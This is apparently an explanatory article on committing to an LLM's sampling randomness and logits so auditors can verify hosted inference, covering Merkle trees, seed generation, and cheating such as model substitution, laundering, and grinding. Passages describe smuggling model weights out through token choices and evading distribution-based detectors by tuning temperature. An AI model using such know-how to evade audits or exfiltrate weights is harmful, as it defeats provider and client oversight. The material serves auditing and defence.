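# Committing to a Language Model's Sampling Randomness and Intermediate Values for Later Verification

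## What is committed, by whom and against what

A large language model is a program that produces text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Most users of the largest models are clients of a company, the provider, that runs the model on their prompts and charges for the text it returns. The client sees the text but not the computation that produced it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, lists four things the client cannot tell from the text alone: which model produced it, whether the provider used less precise weights (the model's learned numbers) than it advertised, whether the provider cut the answer short, and whether it made its random choices with the randomness it had promised.

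One remedy is to make the provider commit to what it computed before anyone asks to check it. While the model runs, the provider stores a record for each token, with the numbers the model computed and the randomness that picked the token. It then publishes a commitment, a short cryptographic value that binds the provider to the records without revealing them. Later an auditor, who may be the client or a third party, chooses some records for the provider to reveal and checks them against the commitment and its own computation. Nearly all the work on this dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it exists only as preprints, so most of the measurements are self-reported.

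### How a model picks a token

Generation is a loop. The model takes the context, meaning the prompt and every token produced so far, and computes one score for each entry in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities, a random number picks one token, the token joins the context, and the loop starts again until a stop token or a length limit ends it. With logits z and a setting T, the temperature, the probability of token i is

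p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.107, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At temperature 0.5 the same logits give 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely, and as the temperature approaches zero, that token's probability approaches 1. Always choosing the highest-scoring token is called greedy decoding. Many providers also remove unlikely tokens before sampling, for instance by keeping only the k highest-scoring ones.

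Inverse-transform sampling picks a token by laying the token probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and drawing a number u uniformly from that line. Token A occupies the stretch up to 0.665, B the stretch from there to 0.910, and C the rest, so u = 0.60 gives A and u = 0.70 gives B. At temperature 0.5, u = 0.70 would have given A, so the record must also include the temperature.

The other common rule, Gumbel-max sampling, draws a separate random number u_i for each token. The software computes the noise g_i = −ln(−ln u_i) and picks the token with the largest z_i + T·g_i. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for its audits. With draws of 0.30, 0.80 and 0.50, the noise is −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37, and the scores at temperature 1 are 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, so the software picks B. Each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability, so the two rules produce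 the same distribution. They can still pick different tokens at any given step, so an auditor has to know which rule the provider used. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the inference programs Ollama and HuggingFace use the inverse transform, while vLLM, a widely used serving engine, uses Gumbel-max.

Neither rule needs fresh randomness at each step. The software can expand one short value, the seed, into as many random-looking numbers as needed, for example by hashing the seed with the token's position. Anyone who has the seed can reproduce them. Once the sampling rule and its settings are fixed, the token is a deterministic function of the logits and the randomness. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, write this as d = S(ℓ, r), where ℓ is the logits and r is the randomness.

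The provider needs to commit to both the logits and the random number u used for sampling. If it committed only to the logits 2, 1 and 0, it could justify token A by claiming u = 0.30, B by claiming u = 0.70, or C by claiming u = 0.95. If it committed only to u = 0.70, it could adjust the logits until 0.70 selected the token it wanted. Guo and colleagues have the server commit to the logits at each decision and argue that these are enough to reproduce the choice because the selection step is deterministic. That is true only if something else has already fixed the randomness. LambdaClass' *CommitLLM*, an open-source protocol still in development, covers both inputs, since the provider's receipt binds the sampling randomness along with the prompt, the execution trace and the token count.

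### Commitments and Merkle trees

To commit to a message, the provider appends fresh random bits, called a salt, and publishes c = Hash(message ‖ salt). A cryptographic hash function maps data of any length to a short string, often 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. The provider later opens the commitment by revealing the message and the salt, and the auditor checks it by hashing them again and comparing the result with c. A commitment is binding if nobody can feasibly open it to two different messages, and hiding if nobody can learn anything useful about the message from it before the provider opens it.

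A reply may contain thousands of tokens, but an auditor wants to see only a few. A Merkle tree lets the provider commit to the whole list of records with one hash and still open individual records. With four records, for example, the provider hashes each with its own salt to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It hashes these in pairs to get h12 = Hash(h1 ‖ h2) and h34 = Hash(h3 ‖ h4), then hashes h12 and h34 together to get the Merkle root, Hash(h12 ‖ h34), which is the only hash it sends out.

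To open record 3, the provider sends the record, its salt, h4 and h12. The auditor computes h3 from the record, h34 from h3 and h4, and the root from h12 and h34. If one digit in record 3 has changed since the commitment, h3, h34 and the root will all be different. The auditor does not see records 1, 2 or 4. The opening is short even for long lists, with two accompanying hashes for four records, ten for 1,024 and twenty for about a million. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the unreviewed work of one independent author, also hashes each entry's address into its leaf, so that a provider cannot pass off a record from one place as belonging to another.

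Such a tree can add little overhead. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a Merkle commitment to one record per token position, where each record holds features extracted from the model's internal state. The commitment slowed a server handling one request at a time by 18.5%. With 32 requests in a batch, the slowdown was at most 2.1%, and the extra data came to 224 bytes per request.

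A commitment does not ensure that the records are true, because a provider can bind itself to numbers it made up. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a commitment scheme, states among its limitations that the commitment binds the transcript but does not establish that the claimed model produced it. To establish that, someone has to check the records against the model.

### What a provider could gain by cheating

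A provider saves the most by running a smaller or less precise model than the one it advertises. If it sells a model with 405 billion weights, it could serve the 70-billion version. Or it could quantize the model, which means storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of the advertised 16. The client will have trouble noticing. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained text classifiers to tell the output of four models from that of their 8-bit versions. The classifiers were between 48.7% and 51.7% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. They also tried a statistical test that compares whole collections of replies. On two 70-billion-weight models, when 20% of the replies came from the 8-bit version, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would have flagged an honest one.

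Some programming interfaces return the probabilities of the chosen tokens along with the text. The first version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* presented checks based on these probabilities as more promising, but a later abstract reports that numerical noise in production systems makes the checks ineffective.

A provider can also cheat selectively. Cai and colleagues describe one that recognises well-known benchmark questions, answers them with the genuine model, and answers all other questions with a cheaper one. This is a strong reason to require a commitment for every reply, made before the provider can know which ones an auditor will check.

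Song lists further ways for a provider to save computation: skipping layers of the network, dropping earlier parts of a conversation from the context, lowering the reasoning effort, and replaying a cached answer to a similar request. Another item on his list, skipping the check in speculative decoding, is closely connected with sampling. In speculative decoding, a draft model that needs less computation proposes several tokens, and the full model, called the target model, accepts or rejects them. A provider that keeps the proposals without the check avoids the more computationally demanding part of the work.

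A provider can also overcharge by overstating the number of tokens. Providers often hide the reasoning that a model produces before answering, but still charge the client for those tokens. Guo and colleagues consider inflated counts a worse threat than a swapped model, since padding the count leaves no trace in the output. A provider can also inflate the count for visible text, because the same string can be split into tokens in several ways. Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, point out that a provider could report "Morocco" as the three tokens "Mor", "oc" and "co" when the model had produced it as one.

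Another threat is tampering with the output text. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, a research centre, developed the CommitLLM protocol with the company LambdaClass. When it announced the protocol in April 2026, it listed text modified after inference among the things a client has no technical means to detect. Rinberg and colleagues worry about an intruder who controls the provider's server and smuggles out the model's weights by encoding them in the choice of tokens. If the intruder can choose any token, each one can carry up to log2(vocabulary size) bits, which is about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 128,000.

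Some of the problems an audit finds will not be fraud. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug in Anthropic's service that systematically prevented the most likely tokens from being sampled and went unnoticed for weeks. They also report that some outside vendors of the Kimi K2 model reached only 61 to 72% similarity to a reference implementation in how the model called software tools.

### Why two honest machines disagree

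An auditor usually cannot run the model again and demand identical logits, because computers round after each operation on fractional numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits computes 100 + 0.4 and rounds to 100, then adds another 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real hardware keeps more digits, but computing a large model's logits takes billions of such operations. Graphics processors split the sums among parallel units, in an order that varies with the chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch. Rinberg and colleagues call variation with batch size the most common source of numerical noise.

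Most of the time the noise changes nothing, because u falls well inside one token's stretch of the line. When u falls near a boundary, the noise can change which token is picked. In the three-token example, suppose one machine computes the first logit as 2 and another computes it as 1.99, an exaggerated error. A's stretch ends at 0.665 on the first machine and at 0.663 on the second, so with u = 0.664 the first picks A and the second picks B. From then on the contexts differ, and the two replies diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same engine, given the same input 1,000 times, produced 80 different outputs under greedy decoding, which uses no sampling randomness.

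The auditor can stop the drift by feeding the provider's own tokens to the model and checking each position separately. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens then match exactly if the seed is shared.

Provider and auditor can remove the noise altogether by using the same hardware and software, with routines whose results do not depend on the batch. Their logits can then agree to the last bit, but few providers run such uniform hardware and software. Solberg instead replaces the model with a version that uses only integers, where the order of addition makes no difference. But the provider must serve that version, and on a standard text collection its top-scoring token matched that of the ordinary 16-bit model at only 86.3% of positions.

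An auditor will generally have to accept small differences caused by rounding, but quantization also produces slightly different logits. The tolerance therefore has to be above the differences that rounding causes in an honest run and below those caused by any profitable form of cheating.

### One audited response, from prompt to check

Put together, the parts give roughly this order of events. The protocols differ in the details.

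1. Before any traffic, the provider commits to the model's weights and states the sampling rule and its settings.
2. The client sends a prompt, and the parties fix a seed that the provider cannot steer.
3. The provider generates the reply and stores a record for each token.
4. It hashes the records into a Merkle tree and returns the root together with the text.
5. Only now does anyone choose what to audit. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a protocol for models that run across many independent machines, the positions follow from a hash of all the posted roots, so no machine can predict them while it is still committing. In the scheme of Guo and colleagues the auditor poses as an ordinary client and reveals itself once it has the response.
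6. The provider opens the chosen records, with their salts and the hashes needed to reach the root.
7. The auditor recomputes the root, derives the token again from the recorded logits and randomness, and compares the logits with a rerun, its own computation of the model on the same tokens.

A rerun requires the model's weights. Anyone can download them for an open-weight model, but, as Song objects, an ordinary client never has them for a closed one. For a closed model, either the auditor must be someone the provider gives access to, or the provider must make the comparison itself and prove that it did so correctly. Guo and colleagues take the second approach, and their prototype runs the comparison inside a protected region of the processor.

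Suppose the auditor draws position 3 and the opened record contains the logits 2, 1 and 0, the number u = 0.70 and the token B. The hashes lead to the published root. The seed and the position give u = 0.70, the sampling rule gives B, and the text has B at that position. Rerunning the model on the prompt and the first two tokens gives 2.001, 0.999 and 0, which differ from the recorded logits only by rounding error. If the provider had used a smaller model and recorded its logits honestly, they might have been 1.2, 1.6 and 0.3, and the rerun would have differed from them by far more than rounding error. If the provider had changed the token to A after generation, the sampling rule would still have given B. If it had also recorded u = 0.60 to hide the change, that number would not have matched the seed.

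## Fixing the sampling randomness so that nobody can choose it

The auditor in that example could reject u = 0.60 only because the seed had already fixed u at 0.70. Without a fixed seed, the provider can record any number that selects the token in the text or, under Gumbel-max, any noise that lifts that token's score above the others. The provider can therefore justify any token with a positive probability, however it got into the text.

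A provider that can choose its own sampling randomness can save money through what Song calls laundering. It writes the reply with a cheap model, then runs the advertised model once over the finished text and stores the logits at each position. For each token, it works out a random number that would make the advertised model's sampler pick that token. It then commits to the text, the logits and the random numbers. The logits agree with the auditor's rerun because they came from the advertised model.

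A provider that launders text from a smaller model must still pay to run the advertised model over it. But the machine can process all positions of a finished text at once, a mode called prefill, and Karvonen and colleagues put its throughput at three to five times that of generating token by token. Suppose the provider advertises a model with 405 billion weights but writes with one of 70 billion, and its costs are proportional to the number of weights. Running the smaller model then costs about 17% of an honest run and the prefill 20% to 33%, for a total of 37% to 51%. The prefill figure therefore suggests that laundering still avoids about half the cost of an honest run, although Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider that has to run the correct model anyway incurs the costs it wanted to avoid.

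Committing to the random numbers with a receipt like the one in LambdaClass's CommitLLM stops the provider from changing them later, but not from choosing them beforehand. If the receipt arrives with the finished reply and nothing fixed the numbers earlier, the provider could have started from the text and worked backwards to numbers that produce it.

An auditor who has no seed can still check how the random numbers are distributed over many tokens. The smaller model from the earlier example, with logits of 1.2, 1.6 and 0.3, picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.345, 0.515 and 0.140. If the provider runs this model and justifies each token with a random point from that token's stretch of the advertised model's line, the recorded u will fall below 0.665, where A's stretch ends, only 34.5% of the time. An honest provider's u would do so 66.5% of the time. The difference is easy to detect over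 a few hundred tokens like this one.

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) describe a check of this kind in *INTELLECT-2*. They trained a 32-billion-weight model on text that outside contributors generated on their own computers. A contributor could have generated the text with a smaller model and run the large one only for the prefill. Under honest sampling, the large model's probabilities for the chosen tokens should have a distribution with one peak near 1, while text from a smaller model adds a second peak near 0.

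But a provider can evade some distribution checks by adjusting the sampling temperature. Karvonen and colleagues quantized Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits and adjusted its temperature until its text was, on average, as likely under the genuine model as the genuine model's own text. The accuracy of detectors based on that average fell almost to chance, while a comparison under a shared seed remained highly accurate.

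### One justified token per step

With the seed fixed in advance, only one token fits the logits at each position. The provider's best option is to feed the same u to the cheap model and hope that both models pick the same token. In the example, they differ when u is between 0.345 and 0.665, where the cheap model picks B and the advertised one picks A, and between 0.860 and 0.910, where the cheap model picks C and the advertised one picks B. These ranges cover 37% of the interval from 0 to 1, so the chance of no mismatch over ten such positions is about 1%.

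Real substitutes are usually closer to the original than this. Karvonen and colleagues often saw over 95% of tokens match even when the provider's setup had a minor fault, so an auditor may need thousands of tokens to notice one. But they could detect a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens. The machine-learning conference ICML lists their paper for 2026, so this evidence is slightly better vetted than most in the field.

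A provider may still draft with a model that needs less compute, provided it keeps only the tokens that the advertised model would have picked with the fixed randomness. Song counts that as legitimate speculative sampling. The problem does not arise under greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers.

### Who supplies the seed

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the random numbers come from a trusted generator, are specific to one request, and cannot be influenced by the adversary. Without a trusted generator, a protocol has to produce such numbers from parties that may each want to influence them.

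The provider could fix the randomness alone by drawing a seed s and a salt and publishing Hash(s ‖ salt) before the prompt arrives. This prevents it from choosing a seed later to fit a finished reply, but it still chooses the seed and can guess some prompts. Benchmark questions are public, for example, so a provider could try many seeds on them in advance and commit to one that produces good answers. A provider that has committed to several seeds could also read the prompt and pick the seed that gives the reply it prefers, unless a rule ties each seed to a numbered request.

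It is safer if both sides contribute. Manuel Blum described how two people who do not trust each other can toss a coin by telephone in 1981, and the same idea, with a hash as the commitment, yields a seed:

1. The provider draws a random string s_P and a salt, and sends the client c = Hash(s_P ‖ salt).
2. The client draws its own random string s_C and sends it with the prompt.
3. The provider combines the two strings bit by bit into r = s_P ⊕ s_C. A bit of r is 1 where the strings differ and 0 where they agree.
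4. The provider generates the reply with r as the seed. At the audit it opens c, and the auditor recomputes r.

If s_P is 1011 and s_C is 0110, the seed r is 1101. The provider could not choose s_P to suit s_C because it committed to s_P before seeing s_C, and the client could not choose s_C to suit s_P because the commitment c hides s_P. If at least one of them draws its string at random, every value of r is equally likely, whatever the other does.

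The provider can bias the toss by aborting it. It learns r as soon as s_C arrives, before anyone else does, and if it dislikes r, it can report a server error and wait for the client to start over. If the toss decides a single bit and the provider wants a 1, one restart raises its chance from 1/2 to 3/4, and three restarts raise it to 15/16. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that some advantage of this kind remains in every two-party coin toss with a limited number of rounds, so the remedy has to be a rule outside the toss. Either a restarted request keeps its old strings, or the client records the aborted toss as a failure of the provider.

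Blum's method needs a new commitment from the provider before every request. With a pseudorandom function (PRF), the provider needs only one commitment per key. A PRF is a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, but the key holder can reproduce them. The provider draws a key K, commits to it when it publishes the model, and computes each request's seed as PRF_K(n), where n is a nonce, a random value that the client sends and never reuses. Neither party can choose the seed, because the provider commits to K before n exists and the client picks n without knowing K.

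The drawback is that an auditor needs K to check a seed, and anyone with K can work out the randomness of every other request. The provider can keep K secret by proving cryptographically that it used the committed key, but such proofs take a lot of computation.

A more efficient solution is a verifiable random function (VRF), which is a PRF with a pair of keys. The provider computes the output with its secret key and attaches a short proof, which anyone can check with the public key. Only one output for each input will pass this check. The provider could apply the VRF to the client's nonce and a request number, then use the output as the seed. At the audit, it could reveal the output and its proof without exposing the seeds of other requests. It would need only one VRF evaluation per request, since ordinary hashing can expand the seed into numbers for the individual tokens.

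Both sides have to agree on the input to a VRF, and the provider must not be able to choose any part of it. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) takes this precaution by making its own random draws depend on a context, such as a session identifier. The verifier accepts a draw only if both parties have the same context. Solberg and Song do not use VRFs for tokens, and their designs are closer to a plain hash and a committed PRF key.

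### Sable: a seed from public inputs

In Sable, Solberg's system for proving integer-only inference, the seed depends on no secret key. The client sends a 256-bit nonce n with its prompt x, and anyone who knows the request can compute

r = SHA-256("seed" ‖ n ‖ C_W ‖ SHA-256(x) ‖ policy).

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. C_W is the published commitment to the weights, and the policy consists of the temperature, the maximum length of the reply and the tokens that end it.

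The server controls none of these inputs. The client takes C_W from a public registry and splits the prompt into tokens itself. Solberg also requires that the client see the full token sequence, including any instructions the server puts before the prompt, and the client rejects a proof if the beginning of the sequence is hidden. This also prevents the server from trying different seeds by varying a few characters in a hidden prefix.

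For token t, the number u_t is the lowest 30 bits of BLAKE3(r ‖ t), where BLAKE3 is another hash function. The program then applies inverse transform sampling in whole numbers. At temperature 1, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become the weights 4,096, 1,507 and 554, which add up to 6,157. If u_t lies 70% of the way through its range, the program takes 70% of 6,157 and rounds down to 4,309. The first 4,096 values belong to A and the next 1,507 to B, so the token is B. Because the weights are rounded, a token less than about 1/8,192 as likely as the most likely one gets a weight of zero, and Sable can never produce it.

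The counter t gives each token a different random number. If every position used u = 0.70, the program would skip the tokens at the start of the line whenever their combined probability was below 0.70. Under Gumbel-max, each vocabulary entry would get the same boost at every position, so the text would tend to repeat itself.

Several sequences can share a seed if the counter continues from one sequence to the next. Sable can process a batch of sequences of equal length G under one nonce, giving token t of sequence b the counter bG + t. With replies of 100 tokens and sequences numbered from 0, token 5 of sequence 2 uses the counter 205. If the counter restarted for each sequence, two copies of the same prompt in a batch would produce identical replies.

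Jaghouar and colleagues use a counter to choose training questions. A contributor's seed is its address multiplied by the training step, plus the number of batches it has already submitted in that step. The seed determines which questions must be answered, so the contributor cannot pick the easy ones. Because the count increases with each submission, the next batch gets a new seed.

### FlashProve-Next: a committed key and two nonces

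Song designed FlashProve-Next for closed models, whose providers want to keep their logits secret. The provider commits to a secret sampling key in the same published identifier that covers the weights. Each proof shows that the random numbers came from the committed key without revealing it. The provider can replace the key but must then publish a new commitment.

Both sides add a nonce to each request. The client's nonce has at least 128 bits and prevents replay. Without it, the provider could answer a repeated request with an old reply and its old proof, and skip the computation. The server's nonce has 256 bits, and the server draws a new one for every attempt and sends it at the start of the reply. This nonce protects the provider against clients that probe for logits. If a client could reproduce the noise by reusing its own nonce, it could alter the prompt slightly, watch when the chosen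 token changes, and gradually learn about the logits. A request counter would also keep the noise from repeating, but Song rejects it because clients could infer how much traffic the provider's other customers generate.

The PRF's input includes the token's position here too. Plain Gumbel-max would need a random value for each vocabulary entry at each step, which would take a lot of computation to prove. Song therefore groups the entries into buckets of 32, picks a bucket by Gumbel-max and then picks a token inside it by the inverse transform. A vocabulary of 151,936 entries makes 4,748 buckets. One PRF call covers 16 buckets, so each token takes 297 calls to pick the bucket and one more to pick the token inside it.

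Even with the noise fixed, the provider can still have some influence over which token is chosen, because the proof has to tolerate rounding differences in the logits. According to Song, the probability that a provider can get a given token accepted is at most about (1 + 2δ)π + δβ, where π is the token's own probability, β is the probability of its bucket, and δ measures the tolerance. At temperature 1, he estimates δ at 0.0025 if the engine computes logits in 32-bit precision, and between 0.08 and 0.24 with 16-bit logits. For a token with a probability of 10% in a bucket with a probability of 30%, the bound is then 10.1% with 32-bit logits and between 14% and 22% with 16-bit logits. FlashProve-Next therefore requires 32-bit logits. The estimates of δ are Song's own, and he has not measured the tolerance for models of around 70 billion weights.

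The server's nonce is a larger weakness. The server picks it last, when it already knows the key, the prompt and the client's nonce. It is supposed to draw the nonce at random, but nobody can check that it used the first one it drew. Song lists grinding, where the server searches for a nonce it prefers, among the attacks that FlashProve-Next does not protect against, along with other small manipulations by a provider that has done the full computation. Blum's order of events would prevent grinding, because the server would have to commit to its nonce before seeing the client's. This would require an extra message before each request, or a numbered list of nonces that the server commits to in advance.

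### How much grinding achieves

Grinding means trying many seeds in private and using one that gives a convenient result. If a random seed gives some outcome with probability p, then n independent tries produce it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For an outcome with a probability of 1%, the chance of success is about 63% with 100 tries and about 95% with 300.

A provider that can choose among 2^k seeds can expect to reach an outcome that a random seed would produce with a probability of only about 2^−k, so it controls about k bits of the output. With 1,024 seeds, it controls about ten bits. If a reply consisted of ten yes-or-no answers, each equally likely to be yes or no, the provider could hope to choose all ten.

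Trying different seeds need not take much compute. The logits for the first token do not depend on the seed, so the provider can compute them once and then test each seed by evaluating only the hash or PRF and the sampling rule. For a longer opening, the provider runs the model once over the words it wants, keeps the logits, and searches for a seed that makes the sampling rule pick every one of those tokens. If the opening has ten tokens, each with probability one half, about a thousand seeds and one pass of the model will usually be enough.

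Suppose the cheap model has written a 500-token reply, and the advertised model gives each token a probability of 0.7. The chance that the advertised model would produce the same reply with a random seed is 0.7^500, or about 2^−257, so a provider could not find such a seed by searching. This supports Song's decision to treat grinding as a lesser problem than skipped computation, at least for a client whose main concern is getting the model it paid for.

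The risk is greater for other clients, because a short opening can contain the verdict, the recommendation or the price, and the rest of the reply tends to follow from it. A provider could also generate several replies to each benchmark question and publish the best one. If its model solves a problem 30% of the time, at least one of ten tries will be correct with probability 97%, and an auditor who checks the published reply will find nothing wrong with it. Each try requires a full reply rather than just an opening, but a benchmark is small compared with a provider's ordinary traffic.

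Grinding is a slow way for an intruder to smuggle out the weights. With a million tries per reply, the intruder can hide about 20 bits in each one, only slightly more than by freely choosing a single token, and each additional bit doubles the number of tries needed. A provider can also grind the selection of records to be audited, which is a separate problem.

### When the client alone supplies the nonce

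The inference engine vLLM accepts a seed as a request parameter, so the easiest arrangement is to let the client choose it. In Sable, the client cannot set the seed directly but can influence it by choosing the nonce. In both cases the client, but not the server, can grind, meaning it can try many values until one produces the output it wants.

A Sable client knows every input to the hash before it sends anything. It can compute the seeds for a million nonces and, because the weights are public, run the model itself with each seed. Suppose the model gives an offensive answer to some prompt once in a million times. The client can search for a nonce that produces this answer, send that nonce, and publish the reply with a valid proof. The model does give that answer with that seed, but readers would think the answer was typical. Solberg's threat model treats the server as the adversary, so it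 doesn't cover this attack.

Preventing the client from choosing the randomness matters when someone else relies on the result, such as the readers of a benchmark score or two companies that have agreed to let a model settle a dispute. The randomness then needs a contribution that the client cannot predict, which can come from a committed PRF key, a VRF or Blum's coin toss. A client that checks only its own replies doesn't need this protection, because it would deceive only itself.

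If the client and the provider might collude, the randomness has to come from a source neither controls, such as a public beacon, a service that publishes fresh random values on a schedule. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) cites a beacon scheme for drawing audit samples. Someone publishes a statement S, waits for the next beacon value R, and uses Hash(S ‖ R) as the seed. For token sampling, S could be the full list of prompts in an evaluation. The wait would be an annoying delay in a conversation but would hardly matter in an evaluation that runs for hours.

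Solberg points out that, at any temperature above zero, a server that cannot grind could still refuse requests until a fresh nonce yields a seed it likes. Like the aborting party in Blum's toss, it can back out of results it dislikes, but now every failed try is visible. To get an outcome of probability 1%, the server would have to refuse 99 times on average. A client that tolerates three refusals gives the server a choice among four seeds, or two bits.

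Solberg suggests that clients count refusals per prompt, or withhold the nonce until the server has committed to answering. Some refusals will be honest, because Sable's integer arithmetic fails on inputs that push a value outside its permitted range. If the weights are open, the client can confirm such a failure by running the computation itself.

A client can also resend the same nonce after a failure. With the same prompt and policy, Sable's formula gives the same seed, so the server gains nothing by refusing. FlashProve-Next lacks this protection because its server draws a new nonce for each attempt.

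## Building the record for each token

Once nobody can choose the randomness, the provider has to store enough about each token for an auditor to repeat its selection later. No published scheme appears to put the logits, the seed and the acceptance bit (whether a drafted token was kept) into one record per token. Guo and colleagues hash the seed together with the logits of the whole reply, but don't include an acceptance bit. *Inference Receipts*, a proposal from the company Invariant Systems, binds the model's identity, the sampling settings and the output tokens, but relies on the provider to record them faithfully. The record below therefore combines parts of several schemes, using the earlier example in which the model picked token B at position 3.

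| Field | Example | Without it, the provider could |
|---|---|---|
| Model and session identifier | hash of the weights, identifier of this request | pass off a record from another model or another client's request |
| Position | 3 | open a clean record from position 40 when the auditor asks for position 3 |
| Digest of the preceding tokens | hash of the prompt and the first two tokens | claim that the logits came from a different context, such as a shortened prompt |
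| Chosen token | B | put another token in the text and blame rounding for the mismatch |
| Logits or a stand-in | 2, 1, 0 | adjust the logits until the random number selects the token it wants |
| Seed reference and counter | commitment to the seed, 3 | use a more convenient random number from the same seed |
| Sampling settings | inverse transform, temperature 1, no filter | name a temperature at which the same random number gives A |
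| Acceptance bit | 1 (kept) | keep a drafted token that the target model had rejected |

The session identifier should be tied to the contents of the session, so that a provider cannot reuse a genuine trace from one session in another. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which checks randomly chosen layers of a model, the auditor assigns an identifier that binds the model, the request, the claimed answer and the policy.

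Fields that stay the same throughout a reply can be stored once, as long as every record includes a hash of them. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* builds its records this way. The shared part contains the model's name, the release of the feature extractor, the layer, a nonce, the provider's public key, and hashes of the prompt and the reply. Each record adds its token position and the 32 strongest features at that position.

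That shared part includes a hash of the finished reply, so the provider cannot complete any record until it has generated the last token. A running digest avoids this wait. The digest for position 1 is the hash of the prompt, and each later digest is the hash of the previous digest and the previous token. If the provider later changes token 2, the digests in record 3 and every record after it will be wrong.

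Each token's record needs a counter, even though the counter often equals the token's position. Sampling software commonly draws from a running generator, where each number depends on how many draws came before. If one machine draws noise for the whole vocabulary and another only for the 50 tokens that pass a filter, their random numbers soon stop matching, even though both started from the same seed. The auditor can use the recorded counter to work out which numbers belong to which token. The protocol must also fix how the counter advances, because a provider that could name any of 16 counters would get 16 tries at each token. A token with a 10% probability would then come up at least once about 81% of the time.

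The settings must include the order of the filters, because it can change which token is chosen. Suppose the provider keeps the two highest-scoring tokens and also applies top-p, a filter that keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities reach a given total, here 0.7. In the example, A has a probability of 0.665 and B has 0.245. If the software first removes C and rescales, A's probability rises to 0.731, so top-p removes B. If it applies top-p first, A alone falls short of 0.7, so B stays. With u = 0.80, the software picks A with the first order and B with the second.

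### Full logits

Most of these fields are a few bytes or a 32-byte hash, but the logits are much larger. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 entries, so at 4 bytes each, the logits for one token take about 513 KB. The logits for a 500-token reply take about 257 MB, while its text takes about 2 KB. A server that generates 2,000 tokens a second would have to write about 1 GB of logits every second.

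The provider doesn't have to send all this to the client, because the Merkle root commits to it. But it has to keep the logits until the deadline for requesting an audit has passed. It can keep only the hash and recompute the logits on request if its machine reproduces results to the last bit. Otherwise, the new run may round differently, and the logits would no longer match the hash.

Because the record contains the provider's own logits, the auditor can replay the sampling step exactly. In the earlier example, two honest machines disagreed about whether u = 0.664 gives A or B. With the recorded logits, the auditor does not have to guess which way the provider's machine rounded, and only one token is correct. The auditor separately checks whether those logits came from the advertised model by rerunning it and comparing the results within a tolerance.

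### The largest logits only

Nearly all the 128,256 probabilities are close to zero, and many providers discard most of them before sampling. In the reference setup used by Karvonen and colleagues, the sampler keeps the 50 highest logits and then applies top-p at 0.95. Storing those 50 entries, with 4 bytes for each index and 4 for each logit, takes 400 bytes, less than a thousandth of the full list. The auditor can still replay the choice exactly because the sampler could not have picked any token outside those 50. The auditor can use the rerun to check that the provider listed the right 50.

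Truncation does more harm when the provider samples from the whole vocabulary. If the 20 largest entries hold 98% of the probability on average, about ten tokens in a 500-token reply will come from outside the list, and the record will have no logits for them. For the inverse transform, the record must also contain the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary, since the probabilities depend on it, and the protocol must place the recorded tokens first on the line. The auditor can then replay a choice whenever u falls in the part of the line that those tokens cover.

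This doesn't work for Gumbel-max, where any unrecorded token might have won with enough noise. The auditor knows the noise from the seed and knows that no unrecorded logit exceeds the 20th. But the largest of some 128,000 noise values is typically about 12, so at temperature 1 the auditor can rule out the unrecorded tokens only if the winning score is at least about 12 above the 20th logit, which will rarely happen.

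Published schemes differ in what they record. According to Karvonen and colleagues, LOGIC collects the 20 highest log-probabilities at sampled positions. Guo and colleagues say their commitment covers the full logits, but they offer an optimization that stores only the indices of the top entries, typically about 20. They estimate that even the largest open-source models then need about 1 KB per token, which is only plausible for the shortened form.

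Replaying the sampling step requires the logits as well as the indices. Suppose K is 2, the record lists only the indices of A and B, and u is 0.70. If their logits were 2 and 1, A would occupy the line up to 0.731 and the sampler would pick A. If they were 1.5 and 1, A's stretch would end at 0.622 and the sampler would pick B. Without recorded logits, the auditor has to take them from a rerun, which brings back the uncertainty about rounding.

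The recorded list can be used to test whether its entries could have been the top ones. Guo and colleagues measure the smallest total change to the rerun's logits that would make the list correct. Suppose the rerun gives four tokens the logits 2, 1, 0.99 and 0, and the record lists the first and third as the top two. A change of 0.01 would make the list correct, so rounding could explain the mismatch. If the record lists the first and fourth instead, the logits would have to change by 1 in total.

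The same trick works for the choice of experts in a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer sends a token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts are selected, after which the logits may differ by far more than rounding error. Guo and colleagues therefore also record the selected experts, so that the rerun can use the same ones. These records may account for most of their 1 KB. A model with 60 such layers and 8 experts chosen in each would need 480 indices, or 960 bytes at 2 bytes each, while 20 token indices take only 80 bytes.

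### A hash of the logits

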